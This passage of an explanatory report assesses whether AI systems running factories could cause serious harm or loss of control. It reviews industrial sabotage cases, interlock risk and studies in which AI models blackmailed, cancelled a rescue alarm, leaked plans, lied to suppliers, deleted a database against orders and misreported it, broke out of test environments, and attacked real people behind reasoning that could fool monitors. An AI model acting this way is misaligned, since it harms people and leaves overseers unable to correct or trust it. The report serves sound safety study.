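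Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning cylinders that separate uranium, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems specialist who analysed the code, concluded that an earlier version had tampered with the system protecting the centrifuges from excess pressure.

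Germany's Federal Office for Information Security described the third case in its annual report for 2014. Attackers moved from a steel mill's office network into its production network. Control components there began to fail, and the staff could no longer shut down a blast furnace in a controlled way. The office did not name the mill or say whether the attackers meant to damage the furnace.

In May 2026, the cold rooms at an Israeli food factory were warming up, and the refrigeration engineers who went there expected a mechanical failure. According to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*, they found that an intruder had changed the plant's refrigeration settings and safety limits. On the newer of the plant's two refrigeration systems, the intruder had also erased the controller's configuration and forced valves to stay open. The staff could not undo any of this because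 a password had been changed. Profero, a security firm that worked on the case, blamed a group directed by the Iranian state.

| Case | What broke | Recovery | Known injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora test, 2007 | One generator | None needed, since it was a test | None |
| Stuxnet, about 2009–10 | About 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges, by one estimate | Iran replaced them within months | None |
| German steel mill, reported 2014 | "Massive" damage to the plant | Not published | None |
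| Israeli food factory, 2026 | Three compressors | One system the same night, the other in most of a week | None |

The estimate for Natanz comes from the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. Others doubt that Stuxnet delayed Iran much, because the plant's total output of enriched uranium kept growing.

The Israeli factory shows how much recovery depends on whether anything physical has broken. On the older refrigeration system, the intruder had changed only settings, which engineers corrected in a night. On the newer one, where compressors had to be replaced, they had to trace the wiring and set up the controller from scratch. The new compressors did not match the originals, so the engineers also had to rework the system around them, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*.

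As far as outsiders can tell, none of the four incidents caused damage close to $1.4 billion, the minimum at which Stix and colleagues count an incident as loss of control. But four cases are a small and skewed sample, because companies have little reason to publicise such incidents and the famous ones are those in which something broke.

Commands have also injured people. In 2008, a 14-year-old in the Polish city of Łódź used a homemade device to switch tram points, derailing four trams and injuring 12 people. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) mentions him in connection with a similar incident in Taiwan, which delayed four trains by 48 minutes.

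### How bad one plant can get

The 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, is the usual example of how much harm a single plant can do. On the night of 2 December, a runaway reaction in a storage tank at a Union Carbide pesticide plant released more than 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a very toxic gas, over crowded districts nearby. Edward Broughton reports at least 3,800 immediate deaths in a 2005 review in *Environmental Health*. Many thousands more died early or fell ill, and the Indian government later counted over 550,000 injured.

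The plant's safeguards were little use that night. Managers had shut down the tank's cooling system months earlier, the flare that should have burned off escaping gas was out of service, and the equipment for neutralising the gas could not handle that much. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker, while most other investigators blamed bad design and neglect. Whoever was right, the death toll was so high because of what the tank held and how many people lived beside it.

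Most factories hold nothing comparable. Commands can release only the energy and materials that are already on the site or that its equipment can bring in. The metal-parts plant has a hot furnace with its fuel, some oil and a lot of moving machinery. A bad command there could kill people in the building, but it could not poison a city. The European Union's special rules for sites that keep large quantities of dangerous substances apply to about 12,000 sites. Some of these are fuel depots, like Buncefield, but even if all of them were factories, they would make up well under 1% of the EU's roughly 2 million manufacturing firms.

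A plant that stores nothing dangerous can still cause harm elsewhere through its products. Airbag inflators from the Japanese company Takata, for instance, could burst and throw metal fragments at the driver. They killed more than 30 people worldwide, and car makers had to recall tens of millions of them. The main cause was a propellant that deteriorated with age, though some early recalls involved production mistakes. If an AI hardened shafts badly for a year, the harm would also occur on roads far from the plant, and much later.

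Stopping a plant can also harm the people who depend on it. In January 2024, attackers sent unauthorised commands to the heating controls of a Ukrainian district energy company. More than 600 apartment buildings lost heating in sub-zero weather, and restoring it took about two days, according to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation.

A similar attack in Poland did much less damage. On the morning of 29 December 2025, attackers stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. According to the *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cybersecurity teams, the operators responded quickly enough that no customer lost heat or electricity. They reset the controllers and loaded backup copies of the control programs. At first they thought a contractor doing maintenance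 had made a mistake. People could mistake an AI's harmful commands for a contractor's error too.

### What interlocks are worth

Engineers estimate the risk of an accident from how often a dangerous condition arises and how often the protection then fails. Suppose the furnace at the metal-parts plant overheats dangerously once every 10 years, and the interlock that should cut off its fuel fails 1 time in 100. An accident would then happen about once every 10 × 100 = 1,000 years.

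The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. If whatever overheats the furnace sometimes disables the interlock as well, the accident rate is

d × [c + (1 − c) × p]

where d is the number of dangerous conditions a year, p is the chance that the interlock fails by itself, and c is the share of dangerous conditions in which the same cause disables it. With d = 0.1, p = 0.01 and c = 10%, the rate is 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.0109 a year, or about once in 92 years. A shared cause that operates in only one case out of ten has made the accident almost 11 times as frequent.

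| Dangerous condition | Shared cause disables the interlock | Interlock fails by itself | One accident in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | Never | 1 time in 100 | 1,000 years |
| Once in 10 years | 10% of cases | 1 time in 100 | 92 years |
| Once in 10 years | 10% of cases | 1 time in 1,000 | 99 years |
| Once in 10 years | 1% of cases | 1 time in 100 | 500 years |
| Once a year | 10% of cases | 1 time in 100 | 9 years |

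Using an interlock that is ten times as reliable barely reduces the number of accidents, because nearly all the remaining ones come from the shared cause, so making that cause ten times rarer helps much more. The last row is for an AI that runs the furnace closer to its limits to save time, so that the furnace overheats once a year instead of once every ten years.

An AI that controlled both the furnace and the interlock would be a shared cause of failure, because one false belief could lead it to overheat the furnace and disable the interlock's protection. Suppose it wrongly concludes that the temperature sensors are reading too high. It turns up the heat to compensate, and for the same reason it raises the temperature at which the interlock cuts off the fuel. Nobody has measured how often this would happen with a real AI, so the 10% is only an illustration.

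Firms could have ordinary reasons for giving an AI the authority to bypass interlocks. Staff sometimes do this temporarily to start up or test equipment, and if an AI ran a plant overnight, someone would have to stay awake to do it unless the AI could. An AI might also cause an unsafe change without formal authority. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), from the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes a hypothetical AI assistant at an electricity grid that draws on a document an attacker has altered. The assistant recommends an unsafe action that looks like normal procedure, and an operator short of time accepts it. This may change the grid's protection settings, even though the assistant can only give advice.

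Attackers have reached safety systems outside the Israeli factory too. In 2017, intruders got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, as designed, and investigators later found the intrusion. This was fortunate, because software that can reach a safety controller may also be able to stop it from responding.

Protection that takes no commands avoids the problem. At the Israeli factory, the intruder changed the safety limits in the software, but the relief valves still opened under pressure and let the carbon dioxide out. The factory lost its gas and three compressors, but probably avoided a burst pipe or vessel. Some controllers also have a physical switch that blocks remote changes to their program, and an advisory from IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, recommends that owners use it. An AI would need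 a robot or an employee's help to turn such a switch.

The formula treats failures as chance events, which suits an AI that makes mistakes. It is a poor guide to a misaligned AI that wants to cause damage, because that AI could deliberately overheat the furnace on a day when the interlock was out for maintenance. A fully separate interlock would still limit what it could do on other days.

### Whether an AI would know how to break a plant

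Attackers have rarely damaged heavy machinery, partly because few of them understand it. Help Net Security bases this argument on Kaspersky's review of about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, only a handful of which reached any machines. Sending commands to an industrial controller is easy, but an attacker has to understand refrigeration to know which ones will destroy a compressor, and people usually learn that by working in the industry for years.

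The cases fit this explanation fairly well. According to the German government report, the steel mill's attackers knew both the controls and the production process in detail. By contrast, ZionSiphon, malicious software aimed at Israeli water plants, had unfinished code for opening valves, and a programming error made the software delete itself before reaching that code.

However, attackers need hardly any process knowledge when the way to cause harm is obvious. Everyone knows that food spoils in a warm freezer. When hackers turned up the temperature in hundreds of French shops in October 2026, Saher Naumaan of the security firm Proofpoint said the attacks were less a measure of Iran's skill than of "how exposed these systems are". The boy in Łódź needed to know about tram points but did not need an engineering degree. The need for process knowledge therefore protects a blast furnace or a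 chemical reactor much better than a cold store.

AI could give attackers some of the knowledge they lack. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an intruder used the language models Claude and GPT-4.1 to help break into nine Mexican government bodies. At the water utility in Monterrey, the intruder was looking for data to steal. Claude identified a connection to the industrial controls as a valuable target and, when instructed, tried to guess the passwords, but failed. Help Net Security considers the identification the important step, because the intruder then knew what was worth attacking. Identifying the connection was still only the start of an attack, because knowing how to damage the pumps behind it is much harder.

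In August 2026, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write programs that probe and read industrial controllers. The agencies thought the attackers were mostly preparing for later operations, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This is evidence that AI makes the programming easier, although programming was already the easier part of such an attack.

An AI employed to run a plant would start with most of what these attackers lacked. The firm would give it the manuals, maintenance records, sensor readings and valid passwords because it would need them to do its job. An AI that keeps a furnace within safe limits has to know those limits, and it could use much of the same information to exceed them. Outsiders' lack of process knowledge has protected plants from them, but it would offer little protection against an AI that already has that knowledge.

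Gaps in an AI's knowledge of a plant would offer some protection. Plants rarely operate near the point where they break, so their records contain little about what happens there. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what staff know isn't written down, and this applies especially to an old plant that people have modified many times. An AI trying to wreck a furnace might therefore fail, and a failed attempt would probably alert the staff. But a general-purpose AI that can read every manual and ask an engineer to explain a drawing would know far more than a narrow program that adjusts one temperature.

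Knowledge of the process can help an AI sabotage a plant, but it also helps the AI avoid accidents. An AI that doesn't know liquid can wreck a compressor is more likely to send liquid into it. If owners withheld this knowledge to prevent sabotage, they would make mistakes more likely, so limiting the AI's actions seems a better safeguard than limiting its knowledge.

### One plant and hundreds at once

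A single wrecked plant is usually a problem for its owners, workers and neighbours. If hundreds fail together, there may not be enough technicians, spare parts or alternative suppliers. The attacks on refrigeration in late 2026 are the clearest recent example.

Early on 12 October, hackers took remote control of refrigeration at about 700 sites in France, mostly supermarkets. Temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, according to The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). Some units overheated and caught fire, and French agencies counted at least 15 fires, according to The Korea Times' *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (2026). France accused Iran's Revolutionary Guards of the attacks, but Iran routinely denies such operations. The same campaign reached several small hydroelectric plants, with effects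 that the French cybersecurity agency called "moderate", according to Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026).

In November, a second wave of refrigerator hacks hit more than 100 businesses in several European countries. A Belgian butchery owner lost about €15,000 worth of meat. Cybernews' *Who's behind the wave of refrigerator hacks that hit Europe* describes an attack on a shop in Stockholm that began at about 2 a.m. and went unnoticed by staff for hours. Hackers also reached the cold storage of French blood banks, where staff had to move some of the blood. That incident would rank low on a scale that measures harm in money, even though people could have died if the blood had been lost.

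Supermarket chains connect their refrigerators to the internet so they can monitor temperatures in hundreds of stores, save energy, and let technicians fix faults remotely. Business Standard's *European supermarket fridges hit by cyberattacks again* reports that French investigators traced the failures to outdated control modules from two manufacturers. Shops with different owners used these vulnerable modules, so their refrigerators failed together.

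Recovery takes longer when many sites fail at once. The owner of a butcher's shop in Athens told reporters that a technician needed two hours to regain control of one refrigeration unit. At that rate, 100 technicians would need 14 hours to deal with 700 sites, not counting travel, and the food at most sites would spoil long before a technician arrived. The wait would be even longer if machines were broken, because parts would run out. One factory can buy three compressors that almost fit, but several hundred factories looking for the same compressor in the same week would soon exhaust the stock.

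The harm to the public depends on both the number of suppliers that fail and their share of the total. The 700 French sites were equivalent to about 7% of the country's supermarkets. If 7% of supermarkets close, each of the others has to serve about 8% more customers, which they can do. If 70% close, each of the others has to serve more than three times as many. An AI that ran most of a country's supermarkets could therefore cause a food shortage, while one that ran 7% of them could disrupt shopping for about a week.

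Even the French attack caused fairly small financial losses. An owner put the national cost in the tens of millions of euros. If the total was €35 million, the average loss was €50,000 a site. The security firm Forescout has counted nearly 13,000 vulnerable refrigeration systems in 99 countries. Losses of €50,000 at each would come to about €650 million, still well short of $1.4 billion. The explosion at a single depot, Buncefield, cost more than that. The cost can therefore depend more on what each site contains than on how many sites fail.

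Differences between sites limited several of these attacks. *UK finds fix for fridge and freezer vulnerability after European hacks* (2026) reports that Britain seemed to have largely escaped them because its refrigeration industry uses different devices, but security specialists then found a flaw in some of those too. In Sweden, the grocery chain ICA said all 23 of its affected stores had connected their equipment outside its central network, and only eight had to throw food away, according to TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*.

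On the day of the attack on the heating plant, the same attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and damaged equipment that let the grid company control them remotely. The farms kept generating electricity. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), the grid would have stayed stable even if all of them had stopped. The attack was at least partly automated, and at some sites it failed against computers that did not use the default password.

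There is no public record of anyone wrecking heavy machinery at hundreds of plants at once. The French attackers mostly changed one simple setting on similar devices, whereas the intruder at the Israeli factory needed to understand that factory's equipment. Steel mills and chemical plants differ so much that an attacker would have to learn each one separately.

A general-purpose AI running many plants could weaken that protection, because it would already know each plant it ran. Thapa and colleagues warn that seemingly independent organisations can share a hidden weakness if they rely on the same AI model or supplier. The machines would still differ, so a flaw that ruins a furnace in one plant might only waste fuel in another. The danger is greatest where many sites hold something hazardous or supply something essential, and the same AI controls both the equipment and the systems that protect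 it.

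## What AI systems do with authority they are given

An AI that ran hundreds of plants might know each one well enough to wreck it. Whether it would do so depends on how AI systems use the authority they are given. Most of the evidence on this comes from simulated offices, a few very small shops, and incidents in which AI agents deleted data or broke into computer systems.

### An alarm that the AI could cancel

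In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of tests on 16 models from several developers. Each model worked as an email agent at an invented company, where it could read the company's messages and send its own. In many runs it had a harmless goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness.

One test put an AI in charge of a safety system. An executive who planned to replace the AI was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen. The automatic call for help had to pass through the AI, which could cancel it. According to VentureBeat, this power was meant for drills. Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, reports that the models cancelled the call about 60% of the time on average. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 65%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

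This is probably the published test closest to the case of the furnace in the metal-parts plant. The company had already connected the AI to the alarm, so the AI did not have to break into anything. Its permission covered only drills, but nothing enforced that limit, just as nothing enforces a furnace's temperature band if the band exists only in the AI's instructions.

In the best-known test, the AI learned from emails that Kyle was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another test, nothing threatened the AI, but the company changed direction in a way that conflicted with the AI's goal, and a competitor asked for confidential plans. Every model leaked them in some runs, from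 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99% or more for several others. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, the misconduct almost disappeared.

Anthropic's researchers warned against reading the percentages as forecasts. They had deliberately left the models only a choice between failing and causing harm, for example by including emails in which colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind. A model in a real office would usually have other options. The researchers called the alarm scenario "extremely contrived" and did not think anyone would set up a current model this way.

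This does not reassure Salib much, because companies replace AI models all the time. But very few of those models control an alarm that protects the life of the person replacing them. The tests show that many models from 2025 would exceed their permission when they had both a reason and the means to do so, but not how often they would have both.

Some models may also have guessed the scenario was fake. They misbehaved less when they said they suspected a test, so Salib thinks AI might behave worse in real work than in experiments.

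### What newer models do

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the blackmail test. The company thinks earlier models did so because of the text they first learned from. The safety training that followed consisted mostly of chat conversations, which did little to prepare them for work with tools.

Anthropic's first remedy was to train a model on examples very similar to the test, in which the AI declined to misbehave, but this reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the examples to include the AI's ethical reasons for declining, misconduct fell to 3%. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations that hardly resembled the test, in which the AI advised people facing ethical dilemmas.

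An AI's perfect score on a well-known test is weak evidence of how it will behave in an unfamiliar job. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing after Anthropic trained it on invented scenarios similar to the blackmail test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

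Other developers' models vary widely. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 35 scenarios from fields such as finance, healthcare and software. While doing routine tasks, the AI comes across a threat, such as a plan to shut it down, and an opportunity to do something it shouldn't. The scenarios leave out the urgent deadlines of the 2025 tests. The researchers ran each model through each scenario 25 times, then removed the threat, the opportunity or both. Another AI model judged the results and agreed fairly well with a human expert on a sample of them.

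| Model | Threat and opportunity | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3% | 9.5% | 31.2% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1% | 6.7% | 18.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3% | 2.3% | 18.1% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The differences between models are so large that a general statement about what AI does with authority is of little use. A firm's choice of model could matter more than anything else it does. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the smaller versions misbehaved more. This is a problem because a firm looking to save money would pick one of those for routine work.

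The results only partly fit the argument about instrumental goals. If AIs misbehaved mainly to protect themselves or their goals, threats should matter most. But for Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 mini, an opportunity alone produced nearly as much misconduct as an opportunity and a threat together, or more. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in about 55% of runs but showed a full understanding of the situation, with reasons for its choice, in only 30%. Some of this misconduct looks more like taking an available opportunity than carrying out a plan to keep power. The test covered seven industries, but not manufacturing.

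### Running a shop

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real snack shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The AI's instructions, which Willison quotes in part in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. According to The Decoder, it chose the products, set the prices, managed the stock and dealt with customers. It therefore had commercial authority, the highest of the four levels in the metal-parts plant.

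The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* recounts that the AI at first lost money running the shop and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. In a second phase, with newer models and better business software, the shop rarely had a losing week, and Anthropic added machines in New York and London. Customers could still manipulate the AI, and it made legal mistakes. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions later at a price fixed now, the AI favored the idea until someone pointed out that the United States has banned onion futures since 1958.

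These were failures of competence. The shop's owner lost money while customers bought tungsten cheaply, roughly the opposite of what an AI trying to accumulate resources would aim for. The equivalent at the metal-parts firm would be a car maker persuading the AI to sell it shafts below cost.

In Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, a model runs a vending business for a year, starting with $500, and its score is the money it has at the end. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, a record at the time. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. Andon Labs found that it had promised a customer a refund and never paid it, lied to suppliers, and, in a version with several competing machines, fixed prices with its rivals. In some runs it also wrote as though it knew it was in a simulation.

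In this case the owner gained, and the customers and suppliers lost. An owner who looked only at profits would stop using the AI that sold tungsten too cheaply and give more authority to the one that withheld refunds. Narayanan and Kapoor expect errors to discourage firms from delegating too much, but that check doesn't work when misconduct increases profits.

Vending-Bench shows that an AI can pursue its target at other people's expense without acquiring control of anything new. Andon Labs' wording came close to asking for this, but a plant owner who tells an AI to maximise output is taking little more care. The benchmark cannot show whether an AI that behaves this way would also extend its control, because the simulated world contains little besides vending machines, suppliers and customers.

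### The deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a business community for software founders. The user had declared a code freeze, a period without changes, and had repeatedly told the agent to do nothing without permission. The agent then misreported what it had done. The agent already had working access to the database, so it didn't need any more to exceed its permission.

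The agent may have erased the records by accident, although the incident looks like defiance. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt this incident and 95 others offline. Most rebuilds had two versions, one with the hazard identified as the cause in the original report and one without it. For Replit, the hazard was a set of software tests that used the live database, so an agent that ran them to check a repair would erase the records. Current models did this in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database, no records disappeared in any of the 15 sessions.

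Across all the rebuilt incidents, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced the harm for every model. Most of the harm still occurred with a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard. This suggests the models had often missed the danger rather than decided to ignore it. Stix and colleagues call such harmful behaviour a "pure malfunction", as opposed to misalignment, and warn that it could also cause a loss of control.

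Wang and colleagues also sorted 72 real-world incidents in which AI agents caused harm. In 62 of them, nobody had attacked the agent. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23 cases) and taking drastic actions for which a person would have needed confirmation or faced a limit (21 cases). In 10 cases the agent went beyond its assignment, and in 7 it broke an explicit rule.

Among these incidents, mistakes and careless grants of authority were much more common than overreach, which supports the view that an AI can cause harm without having aims of its own. But the sample is biased toward mistakes and carelessness. A deleted database gets into the news because somebody notices the loss, while an AI that quietly diverted a little money or kept an extra password might never appear in a catalogue of incidents.

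An AI system can lose a written limit on its authority when it condenses its records. In one of the smaller cases, an AI personal assistant was told only to suggest which emails to delete. During a long task, it condensed its record of the conversation, lost that instruction and deleted more than 200 emails. An AI that worked in a plant for months would have to condense its records many times, and could lose an instruction each time.

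### Agents that left their tests

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 went beyond the access they had been given. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had given tens of thousands of agents practice targets inside closed environments. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, later read the agents' messages and transcripts. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of METR's findings, some agents were given an impossible task and looked for a way to cheat. They discovered agents in other environments and set up a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

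Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached internal datasets and credentials. Nobody had told them to attack the company, so they seized this control rather than being given it. The access seems to have served the task they already had, so it was an instrumental goal in Omohundro's sense. But the agents had been told to hack something, so hacking something else was a smaller departure from their task than it would be for an AI whose job is hardening steel.

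Wang and colleagues reconstructed the first step, the cooperation. They gave 70 copies of a small Claude model a task that half of them could not finish because another agent had received the key they needed. The configuration mentioned a message board that nobody had told them to use. Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted requests for help there. When the configuration did not mention the board, none of the 70 agents posted anything. In another version, the instructions forbade messages to other agents, and 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. The two results are not directly comparable because the second version also told the agents how they would be scored. The requests achieved nothing because no agent with a key ever opened the board.

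Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that the company had set up incorrectly. One of the models was Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after Haiku 4.5 and so is among those that no longer blackmail anyone in the 2025 test. A model that avoids blackmail in a simulated office can evidently still overstep its limits in a long technical task.

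### Saying one thing and doing another

Also in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people unconnected to its hacking test. The model had authority to attack practice targets. It used fake identities to pressure a stranger who maintained a piece of software. In its reasoning, it often described the people it was attacking as simulated.

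Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether the model had made an honest mistake. They returned it to the moment before the attack, but with simulated tools that could not harm anyone. They edited the summary of its earlier work to add as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. In separate runs, they asked the model directly whether an attack would be harmful and out of scope.

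After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that real people would suffer, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested this way often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said real people would suffer.

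Järviniemi and colleagues think this supports an explanation they call motivated reasoning, in which a model uses a bad argument to justify its approach. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project's files included instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use one. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers counted favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would be odd if the model were simply confused.

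Before trusting an AI with a furnace, an owner might ask what it would do if the interlock got in the way of the production target. These results suggest that a good answer is weak evidence that the AI would act that way. Supervision is also harder, because a monitor that reads an AI's reasoning may accept a false justification. Järviniemi and colleagues say this is why Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in the company's own incident.

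The researchers acknowledge a serious weakness in the experiments. A model that realises it is in a simulation may attack because nobody will suffer, or hold back because it suspects its conduct is being tested. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, out of this part of the work because it recognised the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but its reasoning showed more awareness that someone might be checking its behaviour, so part of the improvement may not be real.

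Companies sometimes act on such results. In September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is evidence that the problem persists in the newest systems, and that testing can lead a company to hold back a model before customers give it any authority. Without details of the tests, outsiders can't tell how serious the violations were.

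| Case | Authority people had given | Whether the AI exceeded it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated alarm, 2025 | Control of the alarm, for drills only | Yes, using access it already had |
| Project Vend | Stock, prices and money of a small shop | Mostly no, but it used the authority badly |
| Replit's agent, 2025 | Access to a database, with orders to change nothing | Yes, using access it already had |
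| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Practice targets in closed environments | Yes, by obtaining new access |
| Mythos 5 at AISI, 2026 | Practice targets in a hacking test | Yes, by attacking outsiders |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Not published | Reportedly yes, in internal tests |

### What "weakly plausible" means

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This is a rating of the evidence, not an estimate of how likely loss of control is. A danger with a 90% chance of happening and one with a 0.1% chance could both be rated weakly plausible if the studies of each pointed towards the danger but were equally artificial.

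The review looked at eight properties that an AI might need in order to escape control:

- agency, meaning the ability to plan and act independently
- copying itself to other computers
- pursuing the wrong goal outside training
- persuasion
- reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how people score it
- self-preservation
- situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in
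- strategic deception

Three of the researchers separately judged whether each study measured the right thing, whether it covered enough of it, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. They settled differences by majority vote. A study that failed on any of these three counts could support only the label "speculative". A study that mostly had to be treated with caution made the property weakly plausible, or weakly implausible if the result went the other way. A property counted as highly plausible only if a study of it was sound on most counts.

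Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. Self-copying was rated speculative because the evidence was contradictory, and situational awareness was rated weakly implausible. No study got the top mark for holding outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues estimate that stricter judges would lower most of the properties to speculative, while more generous ones could raise agency and strategic deception to highly plausible.

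*Agentic Misalignment* is one of the 19 studies and counts towards three of the properties, so the review partly reassesses the same experiments. According to the review, some models in the shutdown tests argued from the company's interests, not their own. Because harm was the only way left to pursue the goal, the models may have been solving the problem they were given rather than trying to survive. The difference has no practical importance for someone in Kyle's position, but it matters for predicting what the same models would do in a plant that offers other options.

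The review covers systems from mid-2025 or earlier, so its grade for situational awareness looks especially dated. GPT-6 Astra often recognised AISI's simulations as such, but Mythos 5 described real people as simulated, so newer models still don't reliably distinguish simulations from real situations.

For AI in factories, the review's omissions are at least as important as its findings. Uuk and colleagues considered only AI that actively seeks power against its developers' wishes. They excluded delegated control, in which an AI acts on what it thinks people would approve of, and gradual handover. A firm that gives an AI its production line, then its purchasing and finally its contracts could lose control without any of the behaviour they assessed. They also acknowledge that a weak grade does not refute theoretical arguments such as the theorem on optimal policies.

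### The trial that nobody has published

No one has published a long trial of a general-purpose AI running a real plant with authority over both the equipment and the money. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of Claude with a robot dog, but in the original experiment Claude was helping a team of employees. Project Vend comes closer on the commercial side, though the most harm the AI could do was lose some money selling snacks.

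Even a successful trial would prove less than one might hope. If serious breaches happen at random at a rate of r a year in each plant, the chance of seeing none in N plant-years is

e^(−r × N)

which falls to 5% when r × N is about 3. A single plant that runs for a year without a breach therefore can't rule out a rate of three a year with the usual 95% confidence. A hundred plants with a clean year would rule out anything above about one breach per 33 plant-years.

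Breaches probably don't happen at random, however. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, almost every model behaved well when there was neither a threat nor an opportunity, and most days in a plant are like that. Suppose an AI gets a real chance to misuse its authority once in five years at each plant, and takes it 60% of the time, which is about how often Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved when there was both a threat and an opportunity. It would commit an average of 0.12 breaches a year at each plant, and would have about an 89% chance of getting through a one-year trial at one plant without a breach. If its owners then installed it in 100 plants, they should expect about 12 breaches in the first year.

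Researchers could shorten the wait by creating such chances on purpose, for example by leaving a purchasing limit unenforced. But a capable AI may recognise that it is being tested. A fully realistic test would have to let the AI do real damage. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to produce evidence of that quality for the most dangerous behaviour.

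## Whether control of some systems can become control of many

If the AI at the metal-parts plant misused its authority, the damage would stay limited as long as it controlled only that plant. A catastrophe would usually require control of one plant to lead to control of others, which is the second half of the original claim. An AI's control could expand because it earns and spends money, people give it more to do, customers come to depend on it, it builds more machines, or it breaks into systems nobody assigned to it. These routes have different requirements, and different people could block each one.

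### Output and authority

A plant's output and its AI's authority can grow independently. If the metal-parts firm adds a night shift and doubles its output, the AI has the same permissions as before, and the owners can still switch it off. But a company with 100 plants could install the same AI in all of them next month, and the AI would then have authority over 100 plants even if none of them had increased its output.

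*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. That figure measures output. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision comes closer to measuring authority, and it reached 26% in August. Both figures come from Anthropic, which two of the paper's authors list as an affiliation. Even if both reached 100%, the company's staff could reject the code and stop the work, provided they still understood it well enough to know when they should.

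### Earning and spending money

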